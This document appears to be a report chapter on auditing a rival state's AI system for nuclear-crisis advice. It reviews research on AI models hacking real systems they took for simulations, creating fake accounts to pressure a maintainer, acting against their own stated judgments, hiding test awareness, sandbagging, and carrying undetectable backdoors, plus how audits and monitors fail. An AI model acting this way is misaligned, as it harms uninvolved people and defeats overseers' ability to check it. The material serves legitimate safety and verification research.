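The opposite mistake, treating a real-world situation as a simulation, has already happened. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

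The evidence that the systems were real was plain enough. When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model now reasoned that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent. It abandoned its original route to the upload only after a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

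Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if the model took three turns in between. Arden might tell its system at the start of a shift to advise restraint while evidence is ambiguous. Testing the system straight after that instruction would provide little evidence of what it would advise hours later.

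Anthropic could not find a single cause. It suggests that models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. A military system would have a similar history, since its developers could train and test it on nuclear crises only through exercises. If it mistook the objects rising from Belmark's coast for part of another exercise, it might recommend a strike as a move in a game. The war games in which models escalate readily would then predict its behaviour better than critics of those games suppose.

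Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe, even though the company had full access to the model and every reason to find the fault. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built simulated exercises of that kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had reasoned, this time correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the figures to the real world. They may overstate the danger, while Chupilkin's second set of ratings may understate it.

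### Answers and actions

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident in its own hacking tests, for which it had deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

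*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full technical study, replayed the incident in a simulator from just before the model submitted its code. The researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or interrupted it with a question. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when interrupted, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when left to carry on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

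Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but its reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, which may partly explain its restraint.

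The easiest audit Belmark could ask for is to question Arden's system and record its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues show that a model can judge an act correctly when asked about it and still commit the act while working on a long task, so the answers could mislead even if the system had no hidden purpose. Their evidence comes from hacking exercises in which the model acts by itself, whereas every proposal from Arden's system would go to an officer. But Arden's system would also work through a crisis over many steps, summarising earlier events as it went, so Belmark would need to watch it do that instead of asking what it would do.

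A second experiment by the same team shows how awareness of being tested can make some models look safer than they are and others more dangerous. Eight models worked through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the three newest Claude models in 1 per cent or fewer. Those newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the team could not tell whether they had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, and it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

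Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Belmark would be wise to adopt that rule. But if Belmark also doubts good behaviour, Arden has little to gain from being tested, because Belmark would count every failure against Arden's system and discount any success on the grounds that the system might have behaved well only because it was being tested. Arden would have reason to take part only if the two sides agreed beforehand which results would count in its favour.

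### Making tests more like the real thing

More realistic scenarios would give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. They would have to match the formats, delays and errors of Arden's data feeds, and their messages would have to read as if officers had written them. Anthropic names unrealistic messages as a weakness of its own simulations, where another AI model writes the human messages. To build realistic scenarios, Belmark would need Arden to show it what the command post's data looks like. Belmark may also hesitate to write them because the best source is its own war plans. If Arden builds the scenarios instead, Belmark must trust its rival to include the hard cases.

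Testers can avoid much of the difficulty of inventing a convincing world by replaying real records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They kept the beginning of each conversation, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The models classed the replayed conversations as tests about as often as they did conversations in ordinary use. When the rate of a prohibited kind of content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for forecasts based on a conventional set of difficult prompts.

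The method also failed in ways that matter for predicting rarer and more dangerous behaviour. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. One form of cheating was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replayed environment and the real one, especially where a model uses tools that depend on outside data. A command system depends on such data throughout.

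Arden does not have a million past nuclear crises to replay. It could replay the raw intelligence from the standoffs it has had, but Belmark would then see what Arden's sensors and informants had detected, much of it about Belmark. Williams and colleagues found that public chat records give weaker but still informative forecasts, so outsiders could test commercial models without private data. Published histories of crises are a poorer substitute, because a model's training data probably included accounts of events such as the 1983 false alarm and how they ended.

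Arden could also tune its system to pass scenarios it had seen in advance. To guard against this, Belmark could write the scenarios, keep them secret until the day of the test and receive the full results. But Arden would then have to let its rival run thousands of chosen scenarios through the system and study the replies. These would show Belmark which movements the system flags as threats and which it misses, information useful to an attacker. If the test ran on Arden's computers, Arden would learn the scenarios, so Belmark could use each set only once.

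Belmark could also measure whether the system behaves differently when it is visibly being tested. Chupilkin recommends that auditors run the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of an evaluation and vary the facts systematically. A large gap between the results would suggest that the system's good behaviour depends on those signs, but a small gap would be less informative because the system might recognise both versions as tests. To run both versions, Belmark would need to control the system's instructions as well as the scenario.

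Unannounced tests would come closest to a real crisis, but no state could safely let a rival run them. To test Arden's system this way, Belmark would need to be able to insert false missile tracks into Arden's working command post whenever it chose. Officers who did not know about the test might act on the system's advice, and Belmark could use the same access to blind Arden before an attack. Arden could instead feed altered data to a copy of the system whose output reaches nobody. This would remove the danger, but Belmark would have to trust that the copy matches the system in use and that Arden has reported every result.

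### What an audit can support

Comparisons between systems, or between versions of one system, remain informative despite many of these problems. Anthropic's researchers say they trust comparisons across conditions more than absolute rates, because an error in the grading affects both sides of a comparison. The two simulations of the hacking incidents support this. Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions by Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent of runs, while Järviniemi and colleagues recorded attempts to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent. The teams used different scenarios and counted different acts, so neither figure shows how often the model would misbehave elsewhere. Yet of the four Claude models in both studies, each team found Mythos 5 the worst by a wide margin and Opus 4.8 the second worst. An audit could likewise show Belmark that Arden's new version recommends force more often than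 the old one did in the same scenarios, provided the two versions are about equally likely to recognise a test.

An audit can also detect gross faults. If a system recommends a strike in one out of ten scenarios, a test of about 30 varied scenarios will probably reveal it. Finding such a fault doesn't require a representative sample of crises, and it also helps Arden, whose own commanders would be the first to receive the bad advice. A fault may still not appear if the system detects that it is being tested, and it is even harder to find if someone has trained the system to conceal it, which is a reason to look inside the model.

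The strongest positive claim that testing can support is an upper limit on how often a system makes a given recommendation under stated conditions. For example, Arden could state that a named version of its system, with specified instructions and settings, never recommended a strike in 30,000 different scenarios that Belmark drew at random from an agreed collection. Belmark could then be 95 per cent confident that, under test, this version would recommend a strike in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenarios from that collection.

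## Can inspecting a model's internals show what tests miss?

A behavioural audit records only what a system recommends, so a system that advises restraint because the evidence is weak gets the same result as one that does so because it has recognised a test. Interpretability methods try to distinguish the two. As a language model processes a report, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates that list at each layer before producing its output. White-box access, meaning access to the weights and this internal activity, would let Belmark's engineers record the activations while Arden's system assessed the four objects on the radar.

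### Three ways to read internal activity

The simplest tool, a probe, detects one concept. To find out whether Arden's system internally represents an attack as under way, engineers could collect activations from many texts about real attacks and many about false alarms, then train a linear probe to separate the two groups. The probe scores each new activation *a* with a weighted sum, *w·a + b*, where *w* is a list of learned coefficients and *b* is a constant. A high score means that the activation resembles those from texts about real attacks. Belmark would want to know if the score climbed as the system read the radar track, even though the system described the situation as uncertain in its written advice. But a probe detects only the concept its builders chose, and it may have learned to detect something that accompanied the concept in their examples, such as an alarmed tone.

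Engineers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a concept to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set: *a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where each *d* is a feature, each *f* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Another AI model usually gives each feature a short label. While Arden's system ranked its three options, the active features might have labels such as "pre-emptive attack", "sensor fault" or "strategy game". The last would alarm Belmark, because a system that mistakes a real crisis for a game may give advice suited to a game.

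The newest tools translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Omitting something important makes the rebuilt version worse, so training pushes the descriptions to carry more information. Training does not directly reward accuracy, although the researchers found that the descriptions did become more informative. When Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. Belmark could not have learned this from a record of the model's answers.

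### From description to prediction

Belmark also needs to know what the system will do with the information it holds, for example whether the system would still advise holding fire with four minutes left if it does so with eleven.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help with questions of this form. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in open models, mostly in replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to see what made the behaviour stop. In one case Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. A second AI model was then given the original exchange and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors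 could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three families of predictor, and a night of automated attempts to use the tools better did not change this. The tools' output usually included both the detail that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it did.

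The behaviours came largely from everyday chats, and the predictors could read activations but not alter them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can alter a prompt can run the experiment, and Belmark should do so wherever it can. It would turn to interpretability for the crises its scenario writers failed to imagine, but that would require the kind of prediction that the tools did not help with.

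Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both lowered their ambitions for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to working on problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete account of a model's mechanisms. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention and finding the causes of incidents (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not think them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A rival with less access to the model than its developer should not expect to rely on these tools alone either.

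Belmark's experts and Arden's would also have to agree on what the tools had found. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that they could, and interpretability researchers have similar worries. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that a neat explanation of how a few components perform a task can mislead if researchers skipped key checks, and it proposes a checklist for such claims. If the two sides agreed on a checklist, they could at least argue about the evidence rather than each other's motives.

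### Searching for a planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can measure how well inspection works. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early game in which the model had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

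Later games were harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave investigators five models, two of which secretly underperformed on tests of ability. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an investigator. The investigators first had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity but not retrain them. They classified one model correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain, they classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

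Probes for deception correctly identified one of the underperforming models on many tasks, and did much better than methods that relied on the models' answers. But they also reacted to the harmless quirks, and the investigators found it hard to know when to trust them. The game had only one team and a few models, so it cannot give a reliable error rate. In the first phase, though, the investigators accused every honest model and only half the dishonest ones, so an accusation, taken at face value, was evidence of innocence. Belmark might treat a false accusation against its rival Arden as proof of bad faith, and an honest Arden that foresaw this would have good reason to refuse the inspection.

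Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, is close to what a state might fear in software that advises its leaders. The agent examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right.

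Using conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals, by using another AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do use the internals, raised the average success rate on some of the easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they did three to four percentage points worse than conversation alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models under its influence often admitted to faults they did not have, which gave the agent false leads.

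For Belmark, these figures are probably too optimistic in some ways and too pessimistic in others. An agent could make nine wrong accusations and still succeed, and because every model had a hidden behavior, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a model without one. The researchers add that narrow training like theirs may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the tools have improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder beat other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without its training data. *Pando* (2026) points out that interpretability can get credit on a benchmark for finding something an investigator could have learned just by asking the model, so such successes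 need to be compared with what questioning alone would find.

### What the model writes about its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Belmark could read it without special tools. This reasoning does affect the advice. In Touchent's game, changing only the language of the reasoning greatly changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch. But the written reasoning can leave out the most important factors behind the advice.

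Karvonen and colleagues also ran their investigator on models that reason in writing. The causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even with the reasoning available, and in some cases the reasoning did not reflect the real cause. Training could make the written reasoning even less reliable. Arden might, in good faith, penalise any reasoning that mentioned a first strike, and the system might then weigh first strikes without writing about them. Someone reading the reasoning could not tell whether the system had stopped considering them. Arden could also train the system this way deliberately, in order to deceive.

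Newer models also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without setting out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as the technology develops. Openly hostile reasoning would still be a good reason for Belmark to worry, but calm reasoning is much weaker evidence that a system is safe, because a dangerous system could easily produce it.

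### A builder who wants to deceive

A deceitful Arden might want a system with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it pass every inspection and change its advice only on a secret signal. Even if Belmark examined the software and watched Arden lock that exact version in place, Arden's officers could add an ordinary-looking detail to a weather report during a crisis and receive aggressive advice that Belmark had never seen.

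In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no feasible inspection can find a backdoor hidden in a model. Their work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. If an inspector can only submit inputs and read outputs, any classifier can be backdoored so that, without the builder's secret key, the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. For certain simple kinds of network, they proved a stronger result: even an inspector who holds all the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Any efficient test would pass both with almost exactly the same probability. If Belmark began by thinking the two equally likely, a pass would leave its estimate at 50 per cent.

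Both results assume that computers cannot solve some problems efficiently. The first needs secure digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The second assumes that it is hard either to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network (the planted clique problem).

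Nobody has proved these assumptions, so progress in cryptography could in principle overturn them. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that researchers scrutinised assumptions about lattices extensively when they set standards for cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. An attack on one signature scheme would not undo the first result, which works with any secure scheme. A somewhat faster algorithm for the lattice or clique problems would not undo the second, which requires only that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If an algorithm did, the proof that these backdoors are undetectable would no longer hold, which would benefit Belmark.

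A larger gap between the theorem and a system like Arden's is that the 2022 result for inspectors with full access covers networks with a single hidden layer, while a large language model has dozens. Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to a restricted class of deep networks, in which no inspector can reliably detect the alteration, however much computing power it has. The key lets its holder make very different inputs almost indistinguishable to the model. Only the claim that nobody else can do this depends on cryptography. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, because the class requires a particular kind of fixed first layer and limits how sharply the later layers can react. Earlier work covered some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge that approach far from practical, partly because even its unaltered models must contain specially scrambled programs.

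Nobody has proved that Arden could hide an undetectable backdoor in the kind of model it would use, but Arden could not prove that its model has none. The auditing games show that investigators can miss even much cruder concealment.

### How much must an inspection rule out?

Inspection can be useful even if it cannot exclude every hidden behaviour. A government that has decided to attack does not need a recommendation from its software, so Belmark would have to judge Arden's intentions by other means. Inspection is more useful for finding faults in the software that could lead Arden into a war it does not want, and Arden has no reason to hide those faults.

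Suppose Belmark thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Arden's system is cautious, a 40 per cent chance that it is dangerous by accident, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous by design. An inspection passes every cautious system, catches nine in ten accidental faults and misses all deliberate ones. If Arden's system passed, the probability that it was dangerous would fall from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent. That is a large improvement, but most of the remaining risk would be deliberate concealment, whose probability would rise from 10 per cent to about 16 per cent. Even an inspection that caught every accidental fault would still leave a total risk of about 17 per cent. Belmark's confidence would therefore depend heavily on how likely it thought deception was before the inspection. The example also assumes that there are no false alarms, and the sandbagging game gives little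 reason to expect that.

Perhaps Belmark could remove a hidden behaviour without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is possible for some tasks in which the correct answers nearly follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear function. Advice in a nuclear crisis follows no such pattern, and experts disagree about what the correct answers are. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a method for language models, but somebody must first identify the signal that triggers the behaviour. In the sandbagging game, retraining on a single correct worked example restored full performance in every underperforming model, although retraining sometimes improved honest models too. Those tests had clear right answers. To retrain Arden's system in the same way, the two states would have to agree on what good advice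 looks like, and Arden would have to let its rival help retrain the software that advises its commanders.

Prevention faces similar difficulties. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a builder could prove it had followed a standard training procedure, including choosing the random numbers fairly. This could help if the procedure were public and both sides had approved it, but Arden's procedure would probably include classified data and techniques.

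### Why Arden would hesitate to open the model

Besides the general reasons for secrecy, sharing the weights is risky because they are a file, and Arden could never take back a copy that Belmark had made. With a private copy, Belmark could run the same radar warning a million times without Arden knowing, changing the track slightly each time, until it found one that the system mistook for weather rockets. Researchers have found such deceptive inputs for many kinds of classifier, so Arden could not assume that its system had none.

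The more powerful methods require more access than looking at a screen provides. A natural-language autoencoder begins as two copies of the target model, which engineers then train further. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs for three Claude models, and a state that replaced its model every few months might need to train a new one each time. The most successful technique in the sandbagging game required permission to retrain the suspect models. The methods most likely to reassure Belmark would therefore require Arden to give it the deepest access.

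Arden and Belmark could do some of the preparation before either side exposed anything of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and finished tools for several open models, and the two sides could use such models to agree on a method and measure its false alarms. Arden could then run the agreed tool on its own computers and release only a few results, such as whether a probe's score had crossed a threshold. Even these results would leak information if Belmark could choose thousands of scenarios, so Arden would need to cap the number of scenarios. Belmark would need some assurance that Arden had run the agreed tool on the same model that serves the command post.

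## Can a rival confirm that the tested system is the one in use?

Arden could pass every test with a cautious system and then run a different one in its command post. Commercial AI services raise the same suspicion. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions providers that serve users a biased model and swap in an unbiased one during an audit. The experiments with added instructions suggest that Arden could also keep the same model and change only its instructions.

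### What has to stay the same

Test results carry over to the command post only if Arden fixes everything that shapes the advice:

- the model's weights, including any later fine-tuning, and the numerical precision at which they run
- the standing instructions and settings such as temperature
- the stored documents that the system can consult and the programs it can call
- the code that turns radar tracks and reports into text for the model, and turns its output into the list an officer sees

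The precision of a model's weights matters because operators often round them to compress the model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) gave a multiple-choice knowledge test to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for a more precise version, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in.

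The live data can't be on the list because it changes by the minute. Arden can hold constant only the code that handles this data, so loaded wording in an intelligence report could still change the system's advice.

Suppose the two states want to establish that a named version of Arden's system does not recommend a strike in any of 30,000 scenarios. They could use one protocol that combines the main tools researchers have proposed.

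### Sealing the system and the scenarios

Arden first gathers everything on the list into one package and computes its hash, a short code that a public formula derives from the contents. The same package always gives the same code, changing a single weight gives an unrelated one, and nobody should be able to make two packages with the same code. Arden gives the code to Belmark as a cryptographic commitment. Arden can also hash the parts separately and then hash those codes together, which lets it reveal one part later, such as the instructions, and keep the rest secret. Each part then needs a long random number mixed in, because otherwise Belmark could hash guesses at a short text and look for a match.

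Belmark can use the code only to detect a later switch, not to learn anything about the system. Arden could have sealed a decoy, so Belmark has to trust that the package is the one Arden uses.

Both states then write scenarios and exchange hashes of them before opening any. Arden has already sealed its system, so it can't tune the system to the test. To draw the 30,000 scenarios, each side picks a random number, sends the other a hash of it, and then reveals the number. The sum of the two numbers determines the draw, so neither side can steer it if the other chose at random.

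Arden and Belmark must also agree on the program that scores the answers. This is fairly easy if the system picks from a fixed list of options, but another model or a person would have to judge free text. Belmark learns the scoring rule and how many scenarios Arden has supplied, but has to trust that Arden included hard ones, so it would be wise to ask for a separate result on its own scenarios. Arden, in turn, worries that Belmark's secret scenarios are really meant to probe what Arden's sensors can detect. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call for methods of showing that a secret test does what its owner claims, but accept that these may never be perfect.

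### Running the test

Whoever controls the computer can fake the result, so the test needs a machine that both sides have reason to trust. Some processors offer attestation, which means that when the chip starts up, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to its maker. Belmark can check the signature with the maker's public key and compare the hash with that of the software it approved. The chip also encrypts its memory to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents.

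Schnabl and colleagues built an audit around this feature. The protected part of the machine creates a new encryption key and attests to it. The model's owner encrypts the weights with this key, and the auditor encrypts the test program and questions with it, so neither can read the other's files. The machine runs the test and releases one score, with a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test and the result.

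The prototype ran the compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model at only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected graphics chips to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, but at the time such chips could not protect a model spread across several of them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that current NVIDIA systems can. These systems also encrypt the links between chips, so a model's size is no longer an obstacle in itself.

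Belmark learns from the attestation that a genuine chip loaded the approved test program and the sealed model. Belmark must still trust the chip's maker and trust that the machine's owner has not extracted the key.

A jointly guarded building would reduce this dependence. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states build, maintain and secure together, where neither can see the other's data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to divide control. Belmark supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the result, while Arden controls the outer room, monitors all communications and searches people as they leave, so that it can trust its secrets will stay inside. Arden would still have to load a military model onto its rival's computers, with only the room and the searches to protect it. However secure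 the building is, the protocol does not address the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test.

### Letting one answer out

Only the agreed answer leaves the building, much as an information barrier shows nuclear inspectors only a yes or no. A yes or no carries at most one bit. A count of strike recommendations in 30,000 scenarios could carry about 15 bits, and a separate result for each scenario could carry up to 30,000 bits. The states would also have to limit the number of tests, or Belmark could combine the answers to find the system's blind spots.

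If the software passes, Belmark learns that the sealed version met the standard on those scenarios, provided the scoring program works as Belmark thinks it does. If it fails, Belmark learns that the software recommends strikes more readily than Arden had claimed, but not in which situations. Arden couldn't examine the failures without seeing Belmark's secret scenarios. Arden would probably try the software on its own scenarios first and agree to the test only if it expected to pass.

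### Checking the command post

To let Belmark check that the command post uses the sealed package, Arden's system could hash every prompt and recommendation as it works and send the hashes to Belmark each day. The same log could record the officer's decisions. Months later, Belmark would pick some entries at random, Arden would bring the full records to the neutral site, and computers there would run the sealed model on the same prompts to see whether it gave the same advice.

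A rerun of the same model can't be expected to match the original run exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that rounding errors and the timing of work on the chips cause small differences between runs, even when both start from the same seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) uses a shared seed to limit how much an honest rerun can differ, and treats larger differences as suspicious. With 300 tokens of output, it rated a run from a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits as more suspicious than an honest run in over 99.9 per cent of random pairs.

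Spot checks work best against routine cheating. If Arden used another system for 5 per cent of its recommendations, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it switched systems for only one recommendation in 10,000, the chance would be 0.6 per cent. Belmark cares most about a switch during a crisis, so it would want to choose the crisis records itself, but those are the records Arden would least like to hand over. Belmark would also have to trust that the advice in the log was the advice the officers saw.

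Attestation could provide evidence sooner. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the working machine will not load a model whose hash differs from the audited one, and it attaches a signed statement to every answer. But Arden would have physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone inserts a device between a computer's memory modules and their sockets and extracts secrets from the protected area. Both work because current chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, and fixing this requires new hardware.

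Guards at a provider's data centre give commercial customers some assurance against physical tampering, but the guards at the command post work for Arden, the state that Belmark suspects. If Arden extracted the signing key, it could attest to a model it was not running. Commercial designs often do not address this risk. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting to properties of large generative models, trusts NVIDIA's hardware and treats physical attacks as out of scope. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a state with physical access.

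### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the sealed weights turn a given prompt into a given answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip's maker. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a general system that translates a model's calculation into a long list of equations and generates a short proof that weights with the published hash satisfy them all. A test result then consists of a bundle of these proofs. If someone later doubts an answer, the owner can prove that the same weights produced it. The owner can generate the proof after the system answers, so Arden's officers would not have to wait for it during a radar warning.

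The proofs take a long time to produce because the work grows with the number of operations in the model. Anchuri and colleagues save time by checking only a sample of the calculation. As the model runs, its owner records the activation of every neuron and commits to the record. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the owner reveals its activation *a*, the activations *aᵢ* that feed into it and the weights *wᵢ* on them. The verifier checks that *a = φ(Σ wᵢaᵢ)*, where *φ* is a fixed function.

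| Method | Model | Time to produce | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (South and colleagues) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds | 0.7 MB | 2.7 seconds |
| Full proof (zkLLM, timed by Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.006 seconds to commit | about 3.4 MB | 0.01 seconds |

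Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. It is meant to catch an owner who runs a different model. It could distinguish two closely related versions of Llama 2, one from before training for chat and one from after, so it might also catch Arden fine-tuning its system after the test. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge records for the chat model, and none of about 3.5 million sampled paths came close to passing.

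They do not claim that the method stops every kind of cheating. If an owner altered one neuron in a layer of 4,096, the basic width of that Llama model, a single random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. The verifier would need more than 12,000 paths to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Each path also reveals some of the weights, so Arden would probably allow the method only inside the neutral site, where Belmark could have the whole calculation rerun instead.

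A full proof avoids both problems, but it already takes over six minutes for a model with seven billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. Either kind of proof covers only one calculation, not what Arden's officers do with the answer.

### How ready are the tools?

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of AI chips are accurately described and follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A state could cheat by defeating either check. They found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expected that states could circumvent the technical checks until research had progressed substantially. The methods closest to ready, such as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, rely on people.

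Harack and colleagues rated rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to raise verifiability only from "very limited" to "limited". A decision-support system falls between the two because it runs on servers, as a commercial chatbot does, but those servers may be in a bunker that no foreigner has entered.

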